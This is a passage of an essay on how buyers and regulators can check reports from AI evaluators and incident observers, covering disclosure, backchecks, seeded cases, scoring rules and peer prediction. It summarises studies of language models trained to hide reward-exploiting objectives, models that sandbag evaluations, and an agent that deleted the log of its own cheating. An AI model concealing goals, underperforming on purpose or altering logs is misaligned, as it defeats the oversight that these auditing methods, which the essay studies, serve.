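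### Why companies want control

Security is the strongest reason for withholding details. A full account of a monitoring system's weaknesses would help anyone trying to evade it, especially before the company has fixed them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety information private: malicious actors could use it, or it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Anthropic presents evaluators as a solution because they can see the private information and give the public reasoned conclusions.

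Trade secrets are a legitimate concern too. Charnock and colleagues explain that even grey-box access can let an evaluator work out a model's size and parts of its design. An evaluator who works for several companies might also unintentionally carry know-how between them. They suggest remedies including escorts, secure reading rooms and temporary accounts. These stop evaluators from taking secrets away, but they don't settle what evaluators may publish.

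A commercial secret can also be safety evidence. For instance, a design that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down could be valuable to a rival and make the model harder to monitor. Someone then has to decide whether the public interest justifies revealing the secret. METR's agreement with Anthropic at least lets METR say publicly that it disagrees with the decision.

Some redactions hide nothing damaging. METR (2025) compared the full and public versions of an Anthropic report on the risk of AI sabotage and judged the redactions justified on balance. METR's judgement is better evidence than the company's assurance because METR is an outsider and saw the redacted text, but METR also had a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

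Critics object mainly to OpenAI's control over what stays secret. According to Zvi, the three dismissed researchers say that OpenAI's November terms make it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants. He adds that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give the company the final say over much of what assessors examine.

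OpenAI says it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce, for instance, intends to return in early 2027 with broader access. This supports treating the present terms as a first step, but it doesn't make the first reports more informative. The criticism matters even if OpenAI has no bad intentions, because readers can't distinguish a company with nothing to hide from one that is hiding problems if both publish the same summary.

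### What readers need to be told

An evaluator can explain most of these limits without revealing any secrets. A reader needs four disclosures:

- **Scope.** This means the systems, versions and dates that the evaluator actually examined, which may be narrower than those in the original announcement.
- **Access refused.** Transluce has promised to report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Requests that evaluators dropped during negotiations matter as well.
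- **Redactions.** The evaluator should give their number and kind, and state whether any would change the conclusions. A count alone is a poor guide, because one missing sentence could describe the only serious incident.
- **Unanswered questions.** These include questions that the company declined to answer, leads that the evaluator had no time to follow and fixes that nobody outside the company has checked.

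In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR discloses that it had seen five passages missing from the public version and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tries to mark each conclusion that draws on non-public evidence, so readers can see where they are relying on METR's word.

These disclosures may make a careful evaluator look worse than one who simply announces a clean result, but they let readers adjust. If A reveals that it could examine only half of the relevant systems, a reader can use the figure of 6.9% instead of 2.4% and ask the company about the other half.

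## How can reports be checked when the facts can be established?

Disclosures about scope and redactions help readers judge what an observer could have seen, but not whether the observer was right. Another person can sometimes check this by rerunning the system, reading its logs or inspecting the same case. When nobody can, a company or regulator can test the observer on cases with known answers.

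### Reruns and logs

Suppose an observer reports that an AI agent deletes files when a user asks it to tidy a folder. A checker can give the agent the same folder and the same request. If it deletes the files again, the flaw is real. But the rerun can't establish that the agent deleted a customer's files in March. Confirming a particular incident like that takes a log or some other trace from the time.

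Failing to reproduce a reported fault is weak evidence against the report unless the checker tries many times. An agent that misbehaves in 5% of runs has a 60% chance of behaving well ten times in a row. The checker would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. The fault may also not recur because the company has since changed the model or because the checker lacks the original tools and files.

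Logs can also be incomplete. The company usually holds them, and an agent with enough access can alter them. In Palisade's bounty contest, an agent deleted the file that recorded its cheating. A log that matches a report should therefore raise a reader's confidence more than a missing entry lowers it. Because both methods start from a report, using them on many reports gives a good estimate of the observer's precision but no information about the incidents the observer missed.

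### Backchecks

A backcheck can reveal missed incidents, as it did in Gujarat, if the checker also inspects cases in which the observer reported nothing wrong. In the earlier example, observer A inspects 1,000 deployments and reports 170. Of the 830 that A does not report, 20 are faulty. A checker who inspects only the reported deployments will learn that 47% of the reports are right but will not find the 20 faults that A missed.

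Suppose the checker also inspects 100 of the 830 silent cases at random and finds two faults, which suggests about 17 missed faults among the 830. The 95% interval runs from about 2 to 58, so A's detection rate could be from 58% to 98%. Because misses are rare among silent cases, estimating their number precisely takes a large sample.

*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) describes a check of this kind on an automated detector that labels whether a language model admits that it failed a task. In the main comparison, another language model reread 50 positive and 50 negative cases from each of three versions of a small model and agreed with the detector almost every time. A separate human check of a broader sample found agreement in 80 of 97 cases. Agreement was 40 of 42 in the groups classed as concessions, leaving 40 of 55 in the others, so checking only the concessions would have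 made the detector look nearly perfect.

The second inspector can also be wrong. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI system read each mammogram first and a person read it second. The second readers missed a cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings. The AI had also missed 32 of those cancers and correctly flagged the other 13. If a hospital treated the second reading as correct, it would overlook the 32 shared misses and count the 13 correct findings as false alarms. Shared misses are a particular worry when one language model checks another's reading of transcripts, since both may have been trained on similar data.

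A transcript is easier to recheck in one respect than pollution from a chimney, because a second reader can see exactly what the first saw, provided the company keeps the transcript and gives both of them access. Pollution can change in the ten days between an audit and a backcheck.

### Seeded cases

A seeded case is one with a known answer that the organiser hides among the others. Seeding measures the detection rate directly, which is hard to do with real incidents because nobody has a full list of them.

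Suppose an observer finds 30 of 40 seeded incidents and wrongly flags 10 of 200 clean cases. The detection rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 60% to 86%, and the false alarm rate is 5%, with an interval of about 3% to 9%. Of the 40 cases the observer flagged, 30 were incidents, so precision in the test was also 75%. It will be much lower in ordinary use if incidents are rarer there than in the test:

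| Share of cases that are incidents | Reports per 10,000 cases | Real incidents among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (as in the test) | 1,667 | 1,250 | 75% |
| 10% | 1,200 | 750 | 63% |
| 1% | 570 | 75 | 13% |
| 0.1% | 507 | 7 or 8 | 1.5% |

If the incident rate is 1%, uncertainty about the false alarm rate alone means precision could be from about 8% to 22%. A company that advertises an observer's precision in a test should therefore also state how common incidents were in that test.

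The same test helps in interpreting a report that found nothing. Suppose the observer reads 1,000 transcripts, picked at random from real use, and finds no incidents. If a share r of transcripts contain one, the chance of finding none is

(1 − 0.75 × r)¹⁰⁰⁰

The chance of finding no incidents falls to 5% when r is about 0.4%, so with 95% confidence the incident rate is below roughly 0.4%. This assumes a detection rate of exactly 75%. At 60%, the lower end of its interval, the limit would be 0.5%. Even with a limit of 0.4%, a company with a million transcripts could have up to 4,000 incidents. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the observer would have to read about 40,000 transcripts and find no incidents.

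With a false alarm rate of 5%, this observer should flag about 50 clean transcripts in every 1,000. In this calculation, "finds none" means that somebody checked those flags and confirmed none of them. If the observer flagged nothing at all, it was almost certainly not working as it did in the test, and the 75% no longer applies.

Observers may also do better in a test than in their ordinary work. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that people reading mammograms found cancers when half the cases had cancer, but missed the same cancers when only 1% did. The readers believed that the rarer cancers belonged to real patients, so lack of motivation is an unlikely explanation. If an AI observer's detection rate fell from 75% to 50% for the same reason, the limit in the example would rise to 0.6%. Organisers can reduce the problem by making seeded cases as rare as real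 ones, but they would then have to mix 40 seeded incidents into about 4,000 transcripts.

Seeded cases may also look unlike real ones. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how easy it is to tell transcripts of automated audits from transcripts of real use. The audits' average "realism win rate" was 4.6%, rising to 32.8% when the auditing system had real system prompts, tools and code to work with. The research concerned tests of models, not of observers, but an observer who can recognise a planted transcript can read it carefully and skim the rest, which would make the measured detection rate too high. Leaked answers would also inflate the rate, so neither the observer nor the company it reports on should choose the cases.

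Breast screening shows what a regular scheme might look like. Chen, Dong and Gale (2014), in *Are abnormalities missed in the PERFORMS self-assessment scheme*, studied three rounds in which about 700 readers each judged the same 120 difficult cases. Average detection was 82%, 86% and 93%. The cases differed from round to round, so the rise doesn't prove that the readers improved. Within a round, however, a reader can't blame a low score on having harder cases than other readers. AI evaluators could judge a shared set of transcripts in the same way, although the set would have to be replaced once its answers were known.

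### Auditors and planted flaws

Researchers have tested AI auditors by planting flaws in language models. In the best-known experiment, from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), four human teams investigated a model that its makers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, programs that score a model's answers during training (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). For example, it added chocolate to unsuitable recipes because it had learned that reward models gave this higher scores. Its makers had also trained it to conceal the objective. Three of the four teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*).

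Four teams and one flaw are too few to estimate a detection rate, and people who know the answer can't repeat the exercise. Anthropic therefore had AI agents do it in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. An agent working alone found the objective in 13% of attempts, and the rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and the system pooled their findings. Tools for examining the model's internal workings and searching its training data were key to success, so an auditor who could only chat with the model would probably have done worse. Anthropic had also developed the agents on this exercise, which may have inflated their success rates.

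A different agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, but with so few cases the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from about 40% to 89%. The agent also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review.

Whether an audit finds a planted flaw can depend heavily on how it was planted. Sheshadri, Gupta and their co-authors rebuilt the original model's hidden objective in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. Two questioning techniques revealed something about the objective in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original, but almost nothing in the copy. AuditBench tests this more widely, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours. Its auditing agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest.

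Detection depends just as much on the flaw. Using ordinary chat, the agent noticed excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a model deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. An average over 14 behaviours is therefore a poor guide to any one of them. The agent could also make ten guesses about each model without penalty, and every model had a planted behaviour. The benchmark gives no false alarm rate, so nobody can calculate from it how often such an agent's reports would be right in practice.

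In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues gave a small team of auditors three harmless models and two that sandbagged, meaning that they concealed their abilities in tests. Two of the harmless models had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors had 160 person-hours in the first phase and classified one model correctly. They flagged all three harmless models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was a sandbagger. In the second phase they could retrain the models, which led them to catch Cedar and clear one harmless model. But they lost confidence that the other sandbagger was sandbagging, so they finished with two right out of five.

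In an earlier practice game with simpler models, the auditors caught one of the two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. The main game was harder because a rival team had built the models to fool the auditors. It was a fair test of whether auditors could catch a dishonest developer, but accidental flaws may be easier to find. Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate detection rates.

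### Track records

Keeping a record of which reports turned out to be right takes little work, because it reuses checks that somebody has already made. The record mainly estimates precision, the share of reports that are right, and it includes missed incidents only if they are discovered in some other way. It also takes a long time to become useful. If ten of an observer's 20 reports are confirmed, the estimated precision is 50%, but the 95% interval is 30% to 70%.

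Records can also favour observers who are reluctant to report. A buyer who ranks observers by the share of their reports that are confirmed would prefer the reluctant observer C, at 69%, to A, at 47%, even though A finds four times as many faults and was worth three times as much in the earlier example. An observer who knows that buyers rank this way can improve its record by dropping doubtful cases. Records from before and after a change in access, payment or definitions are also hard to compare, as with curl's confirmation rate after the project became stricter about minor vulnerabilities.

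### Scoring probabilities

Yes-or-no reports leave out how sure the observer was. Observers can give a probability instead, and the buyer can score it once the facts are known. The usual score is squared error, also called the Brier score, where lower is better. If an observer puts the probability of an incident at 30%, the score is 0.7² = 0.49 if there was an incident and 0.3² = 0.09 if there wasn't.

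A scoring rule is proper if observers expect their best score when they state what they really believe, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains. Squared error has this property because

expected squared error = belief × (1 − belief) + (report − belief)²

Only the last term depends on what the observer reports, and it is zero when the report matches the belief. An observer who believes 30% and reports 30% expects an error of 0.21. Reporting 90% instead adds (0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.36, for a total of 0.57.

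Many rules that look natural aren't proper. If the penalty were the distance between the report and the outcome, an observer who believed 30% would do best to say 0%. The auditors in the sandbagging game also faced an improper rule. To win, they had to put at least 90% on every sandbagger and at most 50% on every harmless model, so an auditor who was 70% sure that a model was a sandbagger had the best chance of winning by saying 90%. Taylor and colleagues think this probably inflated the auditors' figures. The average squared error of the auditors' overall probabilities works out at 0.63 in the first phase and 0.45 in the second, whereas saying 50% about every model would have given an error of 0.25.

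Average scores can also hide differences between observers when incidents are rare. If 1% of cases are incidents, someone who gives a probability of 1% every time, without examining any cases, has an expected error of 0.0099. The observer from the seeded test would score 0.0090 if it assigned the correct probabilities to flagged and unflagged cases, which is only slightly better even though it catches three-quarters of incidents. Buyers should therefore use many cases and compare each observer's score with the score from always guessing the base rate. They should also check a random sample of all cases, because otherwise the low probabilities that an observer gave to missed incidents may never be scored.

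*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) notes that the standard scoring rules assume an expert who maximises expected utility. Paid observers may do so and still misreport, because they care about more than the score. Suppose an assessor pays a penalty of $150,000 times the squared error, and each extra percentage point of reported risk costs it $300 in lost renewals. It then does best by reporting ten points below its true belief, so it says 20% when it believes the risk is 30%. If the penalty were only $50,000 times the squared error, it would say 0%.

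An observer's stake in the outcome can distort reports too. According to *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), a single report is compatible with many different beliefs unless we make assumptions about the person's preferences. For example, an assessor who would lose other clients after an incident might value a dollar twice as much if one occurred. If it believed the chance of an incident was 30%, its best report under squared-error scoring would be 46%. Proper scoring therefore works best when the observer has no other stake in the report or the outcome. It also requires someone to establish the facts eventually. Rules that reward agreement between observers are meant to avoid this requirement.

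### Grading reports by appearance

Readers often have to judge a report before anyone can check it. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, describes three ways intelligence organisations have judged analysis: whether it met professional standards, was accurate, or made a difference to a decision-maker. He considers none perfect. Professional standards are the easiest to apply immediately, because the grader needs only the report and some knowledge of its source.

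NATO grades intelligence reports with a letter and a number. The letter rates the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for unknown. The number rates the information from 1 (completely credible) to 5 (improbable), with 6 for unknown. This system, known as the Admiralty Code, dates back to British naval intelligence in the Second World War. Graders are supposed to judge the two separately, which is sensible because a source's reliability doesn't determine whether a particular report is true.

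Irwin and Mandel (2019) criticised the code's criteria as imprecise. One grader might take "usually reliable" to mean right 60% of the time, and another 90%. Most sources reportedly receive a B2, which Irwin and Mandel suggest is an "accountability sweet spot" because it lets graders be positive about the information without sounding overconfident. If almost everything gets the same grade, readers can hardly use it to tell true reports from false ones. The code also has no grade for what a source misses, so it can't help readers interpret a source's silence.

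Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) asked 74 intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts to rate the accuracy, informativeness, trustworthiness and usefulness of information with different grades. Experiments like this can show how a grade influences readers. Finding out whether B2 reports are right more often than C3 reports would require checking graded reports against established facts.

Drug safety has a more exact system. *vigiGrade* (Bergvall, Norén and Lindquist, 2013) proposed a score for how complete a report of a suspected drug reaction is. *Factors associated with the completeness of information provided* lists its ten items, which include the patient's age and sex, the dose, the outcome and the time from taking the drug to the reaction (time to onset). A complete report scores 1. According to *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases*, leaving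 out the time to onset halves the score, and leaving out the age, sex, outcome or reason for treatment cuts it by 30% each. A report that lacks only the time to onset and the age scores 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. A report that scores above 0.8 counts as well documented.

Few reports reach that level. *The completeness of adverse drug reaction reports in South Africa* puts the share at 11.3% for South African reports from 2017, and cites 13% for 3.3 million reports worldwide. Unlike the NATO code, vigiGrade has clear rules, so two people should reach the same score. But it measures only whether information is present. A reporter who invents a plausible date and dose will score higher than an honest one who leaves them blank. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), which developed the score, ranks possible drug risks for investigation using five inputs, including completeness and the number of countries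 that have reported the problem. This seems a better use of the score than deciding which individual reports to believe.

A detailed report can be wrong because its details are invented, or because they are real but have an innocent explanation. One of the automated assistants in the sandbagging game wrote a confident analysis concluding that there was strong evidence of sandbagging by a model called Baobab. It cited a numbered test item, quoted a piece of impossible arithmetic and argued that a score of 49.9% was suspiciously close to half. Baobab was one of the harmless models, and the assistant had mistaken odd but innocent behaviour for sandbagging.

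Language models also weaken the connection between detail and effort. Suppose that 90% of true reports are detailed. If only 10% of false ones are, detail has a likelihood ratio of 9. Once a model can write convincing detail in seconds, the share among false reports might rise to 80%, and the ratio would fall to about 1.1. (These figures are invented, but the problem is real, as curl's maintainers found.)

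Detail still helps if it makes a report easier to check. A completeness score for AI incidents could measure whether a report includes the model version, the time, the transcript's identifier, the exact prompt and the number of runs with and without the problem. These items are as easy to invent as any others, but someone with access to the logs could look up the identifier in a few minutes.

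## How can reports be scored when the facts stay unknown?

Sometimes the buyer can't check a report against the facts. The company may have deleted the logs, or the logs may not show, for example, whether an agent was evading its monitor or had just made a mistake. The buyer can still compare reports from two observers of the same case. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that score a report by how much better than chance it predicts the other observer's report.

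### Why agreement alone is a bad measure

Paying observers when they agree is the obvious rule, but it can discourage them from reporting faults. Suppose two observers, both like observer A in the earlier example, separately inspect a deployment that has a 10% chance of a fault. If one of them sees signs of a fault, the chance that it is real rises to 47%, but the chance that the other observer will also report it is only 43%. An observer paid for agreeing can therefore expect to earn more by staying silent.

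Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) avoid this problem in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* by turning each report into a forecast of another observer's report. If the first observer reports a fault, the organiser of the scheme forecasts a 43% chance that the second will too. If the first is silent, the forecast is 12%. The organiser then uses a proper scoring rule to score the forecast against the second observer's report, and pays the first observer accordingly. Under squared error, an observer who has seen signs of a fault expects a penalty of 0.245 for reporting it and 0.343 for staying silent, so they do better by reporting it.

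This version assumes that everyone agrees on how common faults are and how often observers detect them, and that the organiser knows these figures. It guarantees that honesty is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no observer can gain by lying while the others are honest. Miller and colleagues add that larger payments can outweigh a conflict of interest. In an earlier example, where reporting a fault cost an assessor $30,000 in expected renewals, the organiser could offset the loss by charging about $307,000 times the squared error.

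However, the guarantee depends on the other observer being honest. If both observers always stay silent, each has a penalty of 0.014, compared with an average of 0.127 when both are honest, and neither can gain by speaking up alone. Evaluators who all hope for another contract could settle into this pattern without discussing it.

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) works even if the organiser doesn't know the underlying rates. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how others will answer, and an answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) states that the serum assumes infinitely many respondents with the same prior beliefs. Under these assumptions, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays respondents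 more in total. The serum might suit a survey of thousands of chatbot users, but an incident inside an AI company may have only two or three outside observers.

### Agreement beyond chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, need only a few observers, as long as each of them reviews several cases. Their score is

agreement rate on the same case − agreement rate on different cases

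Suppose two observers review the same 100 deployments. Both flag 8, each flags another 4 that the other does not, and neither flags the remaining 84. They agree on 92% of cases. Each flags 12% overall, so if we paired one observer's report on one deployment with the other's report on a different deployment, the reports would agree 0.12² + 0.88² = 78.9% of the time. Their score is the difference, 0.131. The table compares this score with the scores for three ways of avoiding the work.

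| What both observers do | Agreement on the same case | Agreement on different cases | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review carefully and report honestly | 92% | 78.9% | 0.131 |
| Never flag anything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Flag 12% at random | 78.9% | 78.9% | 0 |
| Flag the 12% with the same irrelevant feature | 100% | 78.9% | 0.211 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that the cases are similar, that observers who make an effort are right more often than not, and that observers don't collude. Under these assumptions, careful and honest work is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays observers more. The second and third rows show why observers don't gain from laziness in this model, where those who make no effort can only guess.

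Kong and Schoenebeck give a more general explanation of why such rules work. They pay each observer according to the mutual information between that observer's reports and another's. Leaving out findings or adding guesses garbles what the observer saw, which can't increase mutual information. So if there are enough similar cases, honesty maximises an observer's pay whatever the others do. The rules of Miller and colleagues, Prelec, and Dasgupta and Ghosh all fit this framework.

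*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) shows one exception: under a large class of scoring rules, reporters can't earn strictly more by being honest than by agreeing to swap labels, such as reporting every fault as clean and every clean case as a fault. This matters little for AI incidents, because a few cases with known answers would reveal the swap.

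### When a shortcut beats honest work

The last row of the table shows a much more serious problem. Suppose that 12 of the 100 transcripts contain a table of figures, which is unrelated to whether the agent misbehaved. If both observers flag exactly those 12, they score 0.211, or 61% more than for honest work, without having to read anything. The gap is wider when mutual information is measured directly, at 0.53 bits for the shortcut and 0.18 for honest reports. Mutual information measures how much one observer's reports reveal about the other's, which may have nothing to do with the incidents.

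Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this problem is general. A scheme that uses only the observers' reports, with no advance information about how their observations are distributed, can't guarantee that honest work rewards everyone at least as well as every other equilibrium. Their main example is students who grade each other's essays and can see the length and formatting at a glance. This result doesn't contradict Dasgupta and Ghosh, whose model has no such easy-to-see feature for observers to share.

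It is less clear how often people exploit such schemes in practice. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which participants reported truthfully and one in which they colluded to give uninformative reports.

Observers can also share errors without colluding, as two language models with similar training may do. In the worked example, the score would still be 0.131 if all eight shared flags were false. Two evaluators with the same funder might both leave out incidents that would embarrass it, and those matching omissions would raise their score. A high score shows that two observers have something in common, but the organiser needs other evidence to tell whether it is knowledge of the incidents.

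### Rare incidents and cases only one observer can see

For two equally good observers who make independent mistakes, the average score from honest work is

2 × share of faulty cases × share of clean cases × (detection rate − false alarm rate)²

Two observers like A would score 0.088 if 10% of deployments were faulty, but only 0.0097 if 1% were. The shortcut would still score 0.211, about 22 times as much. Luck also matters more when incidents are rare. Over 100 shared cases, chance typically moves the agreement rate by about four percentage points, while honest work at a 1% incident rate raises it by only one. Dasgupta and Ghosh note that the payment shrinks towards zero as one answer becomes nearly certain. An organiser can multiply the payments to compensate, but this also multiplies the effect of luck.

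Small samples cause another problem. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) considers an observer who sees the same thing in every case, as an assessor of rare incidents often will. If the organiser estimates mutual information from a small number of reports, this observer will score 0 for reporting honestly, whatever the other observer writes. The estimate can't be negative, so inventing a few incidents can't lower the score and might raise it.

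Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, partly solves this problem. Under her rule, honest reporting earns the most on average, with as few as four cases when reports are yes or no. But *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* points out that an honest observer can get a negative score under rules of this kind, while one who always stays silent gets 0. An observer who would lose a contract after a negative score might therefore choose silence. Kong's payment also falls faster as incidents become rarer. For two observers like A, it would be about 83 times smaller at a 1% fault rate than at 10%.

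Peer prediction can penalise an observer for finding more incidents. Suppose one of the two observers in the worked example gets extra logs and correctly flags four more deployments, which the other observer cannot recognise as faulty. The score of the observer with the extra logs falls from 0.131 to 0.122. An observer paid by this score would earn more by leaving out the new incidents, although those may be the ones the buyer most needs to hear about.

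The method doesn't work if nobody else can see anything related to the case. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using language models for research in economic theory, describes a proposed scheme for honest grading that failed for this reason. The scheme scored graders against a quantity that was independent of what they had seen, so honesty earned them nothing extra. OpenAI's embedded assessors could face a similar problem because their assignments cover different subjects. The organiser would need at least two of them to read some of the same records.

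### How far the repairs reach

Miller and colleagues suggest waiting until all the reports are in, then randomly choosing whom to compare each observer with, so that observers can't easily collude with the person they'll be matched to. They would also look for suspicious patterns and bring in an outside expert if they found any. Random matching helps in a large crowd but offers little protection with only two or three evaluators. It also doesn't prevent shortcuts that everybody can discover independently.

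An organiser who knows what the shortcut is can easily remove its advantage by scoring the transcripts that contain a table separately from those that don't. Observers who rely on the shortcut then give the same answer for every case within a group and score 0, while honest observers still score about 0.131. But the organiser has to think of the feature first, and two language models may share habits that nobody has identified.

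Another repair is to include some trustworthy observers. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that even a small chance of having one on each case makes honest work essentially the only equilibrium, even if the organiser doesn't know who the trustworthy observers are. But their proof doesn't cover shared shortcuts. In the worked example, an observer surrounded by others using the shortcut would gain by switching to honest work only if at least 62% of comparisons were with honest observers. The threshold would be higher if the cost of doing the work were included.

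Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler scheme. Some of the time, the organiser gets a report from a trusted evaluator and pays the observer for agreeing with it. Otherwise the observer receives a fixed fee. Other observers' reports never affect the payment. The trusted evaluator can make mistakes, as long as the mistakes are unbiased. Gao and colleagues prove that this scheme needs fewer trusted reports than the peer-prediction schemes they examined, even when those schemes use trusted reports too. They also used such a system for peer grading in a large class over three years, and say it worked well.

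Rewarding observers simply for agreeing with the trusted evaluator would still work poorly when incidents are rare. If 10% of deployments have faults, observer A is right 89% of the time, while someone who never reports anything is right 90% of the time. Dasgupta and Ghosh correct for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Never reporting and using the irrelevant shortcut would then both score 0 on average against the trusted evaluator, while A would earn a positive score.

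This is probably the best fix, but it requires a trusted evaluator who can see the same records as the assessor. A company that gives only one outside assessor access would have to give the evaluator access too, at least for some cases. The assessor also must not be able to tell which cases the evaluator will review.

### Scoring free text

Incident reports are usually text rather than yes-or-no answers. Language models can be used to score text because they can estimate how probable one passage is, given another. In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) give a language model one review of a restaurant or research paper and measure the probability it assigns to a second review of the same thing. The first reviewer's score rises with this probability.

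Two reviews can resemble each other for superficial reasons, such as similar style or a summary of the same paper. Lu and colleagues therefore have a language model rewrite both reviews in a standard format before scoring them. In a second version of the method, the predicting model also sees the paper's abstract, so a reviewer who only repeats the abstract adds almost nothing to the prediction and can't get a good score that way.

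They tested the method on 198,444 Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants and 911 expert reviews of 300 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020. They replaced reviews with ones of other restaurants or papers, deleted every other sentence, or deleted every other point. Average scores fell after each change, though one way of calculating the scores did poorly on Yelp reviews with half their points missing. The method also detected replaced reviews much more clearly than a comparison of numerical ratings did.

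Lu and colleagues also replaced human reviews of the conference papers with reviews written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they treated as lower in quality. Average scores fell in every comparison, but the results varied a lot. The table gives estimates of how often the machine's review would still score higher than the human one, assuming that the differences in score are normally distributed, as they roughly were.

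| Machine reviewer | Average fall in score, without abstract | Machine scores higher | Average fall in score, with abstract | Machine scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.0 | 30% | 9.2 | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 2.9 | 44% | 5.4 | 36% |

The two versions use different scales, so their average drops aren't directly comparable. The percentages show that including the abstract helps, but also that a single score is a poor basis for paying a reviewer. An average over many reports would be much more reliable. Models stronger than GPT-4 might write reviews that are harder to tell from expert ones, or that deserve a higher score.

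Lu and colleagues tested what happens when a review loses content, but not when someone pads it. Standardising the text and including the abstract should remove some padding. However, one of their scoring methods lists the points in the second review and asks how far the first review supports or contradicts each one. Claims in the first review that have no bearing on those points do not lower its score. A reviewer could therefore add a long list of plausible complaints and hope that some match. Lu and colleagues leave this kind of deliberate manipulation for future work.

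Padding can also raise a report's score when there is a trusted text to compare it with. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) studies how to score students' peer reviews against an instructor's review, and notes that fabricated comments may raise the expected score when a language model does the scoring.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to answers written by language models. It scores one model's answer by how much seeing it improves a separate "expert" model's prediction of another model's answer. The expert may be weaker than the models that wrote the answers, and nobody has to know the correct answer. But if the models learned the same misconception in training, an answer that repeats it could help the expert predict the other answer and so score well.

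These papers deal with reviews and models' answers, so they don't show how well text scoring would work on reports of AI incidents. A trial could use the company's own public statement about an incident in place of the abstract. An assessor would get little credit for paraphrasing the statement and more for details that a second assessor also found. But the trial would need many incidents that two assessors had investigated separately, and at present it is rare for even one assessor to investigate an incident.

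## How much does one stream of reports add to the others?

An honest, skilled observer can still tell a buyer nothing new if someone else has already reported the same incidents for free. A buyer therefore needs to compare a stream with the others available before paying for it.

### Measuring two streams

Suppose an insurer follows two streams of reports on AI incidents for a year, a commercial feed that costs $600,000 and a free public database. After the insurer removes duplicates and false alarms, the feed has 60 confirmed incidents and the database has 40, with 12 in both. (All figures are invented.) The totals of 60 and 40 are the streams' confirmed volumes. They are harder to inflate than raw counts of reports, in which ten reports of one break-in would count ten times.

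Together the streams contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 incidents. A stream's exclusive contribution is the number of confirmed incidents that no other stream contains, which is 48 for the feed and 28 for the database. If the insurer cancelled the feed, it would lose only those 48 incidents, because the database also contains the feed's other 12.

Exclusive contribution is useful for deciding whether to cancel one stream, but it leaves out shared incidents. If two feeds contained the same 60 incidents, each would have an exclusive contribution of zero, yet cancelling both would lose all 60. A buyer who wants to divide a fixed sum among several streams can use the Shapley value, which is the average number of incidents a stream adds across every order in which the buyer could have signed up. The paid feed adds 60 incidents if it comes first and 48 if it comes second, for an average of 54. The database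 adds 40 or 28, for an average of 34. The two values sum to 88, the total number of distinct incidents, because each stream is credited with half of the 12 shared ones.

Paid reports of shared incidents can also be worth buying if they arrive earlier. Suppose the feed reported nine of the 12 shared incidents 30 days before the database did. If the insurer can stop a fault as soon as it hears about it, and each unfixed fault costs $1,000 a day, the early warnings are worth $270,000. Neither exclusive contribution nor the Shapley value includes this benefit.

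The feed costs $10,000 per confirmed incident but $12,500 per added incident, because only 48 of the 60 confirmed incidents are new to the insurer. The value of the added incidents also depends on their severity. If all 48 are minor faults, they may not change any of the insurer's decisions, in which case their value of information is zero.

The comparison should include everything the buyer could get for free, not only what it already gets. The US Drug Enforcement Administration paid an employee of Amtrak, the national passenger railway, about $854,000 over 20 years for information about passengers. The US Justice Department's inspector general found that the agency could have got this information for free from Amtrak's own police. The employee's information may have been accurate and useful, but paying for it added almost nothing. An insurer would make the same mistake if it bought a feed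 compiled from a free database.

### Estimating what every stream missed

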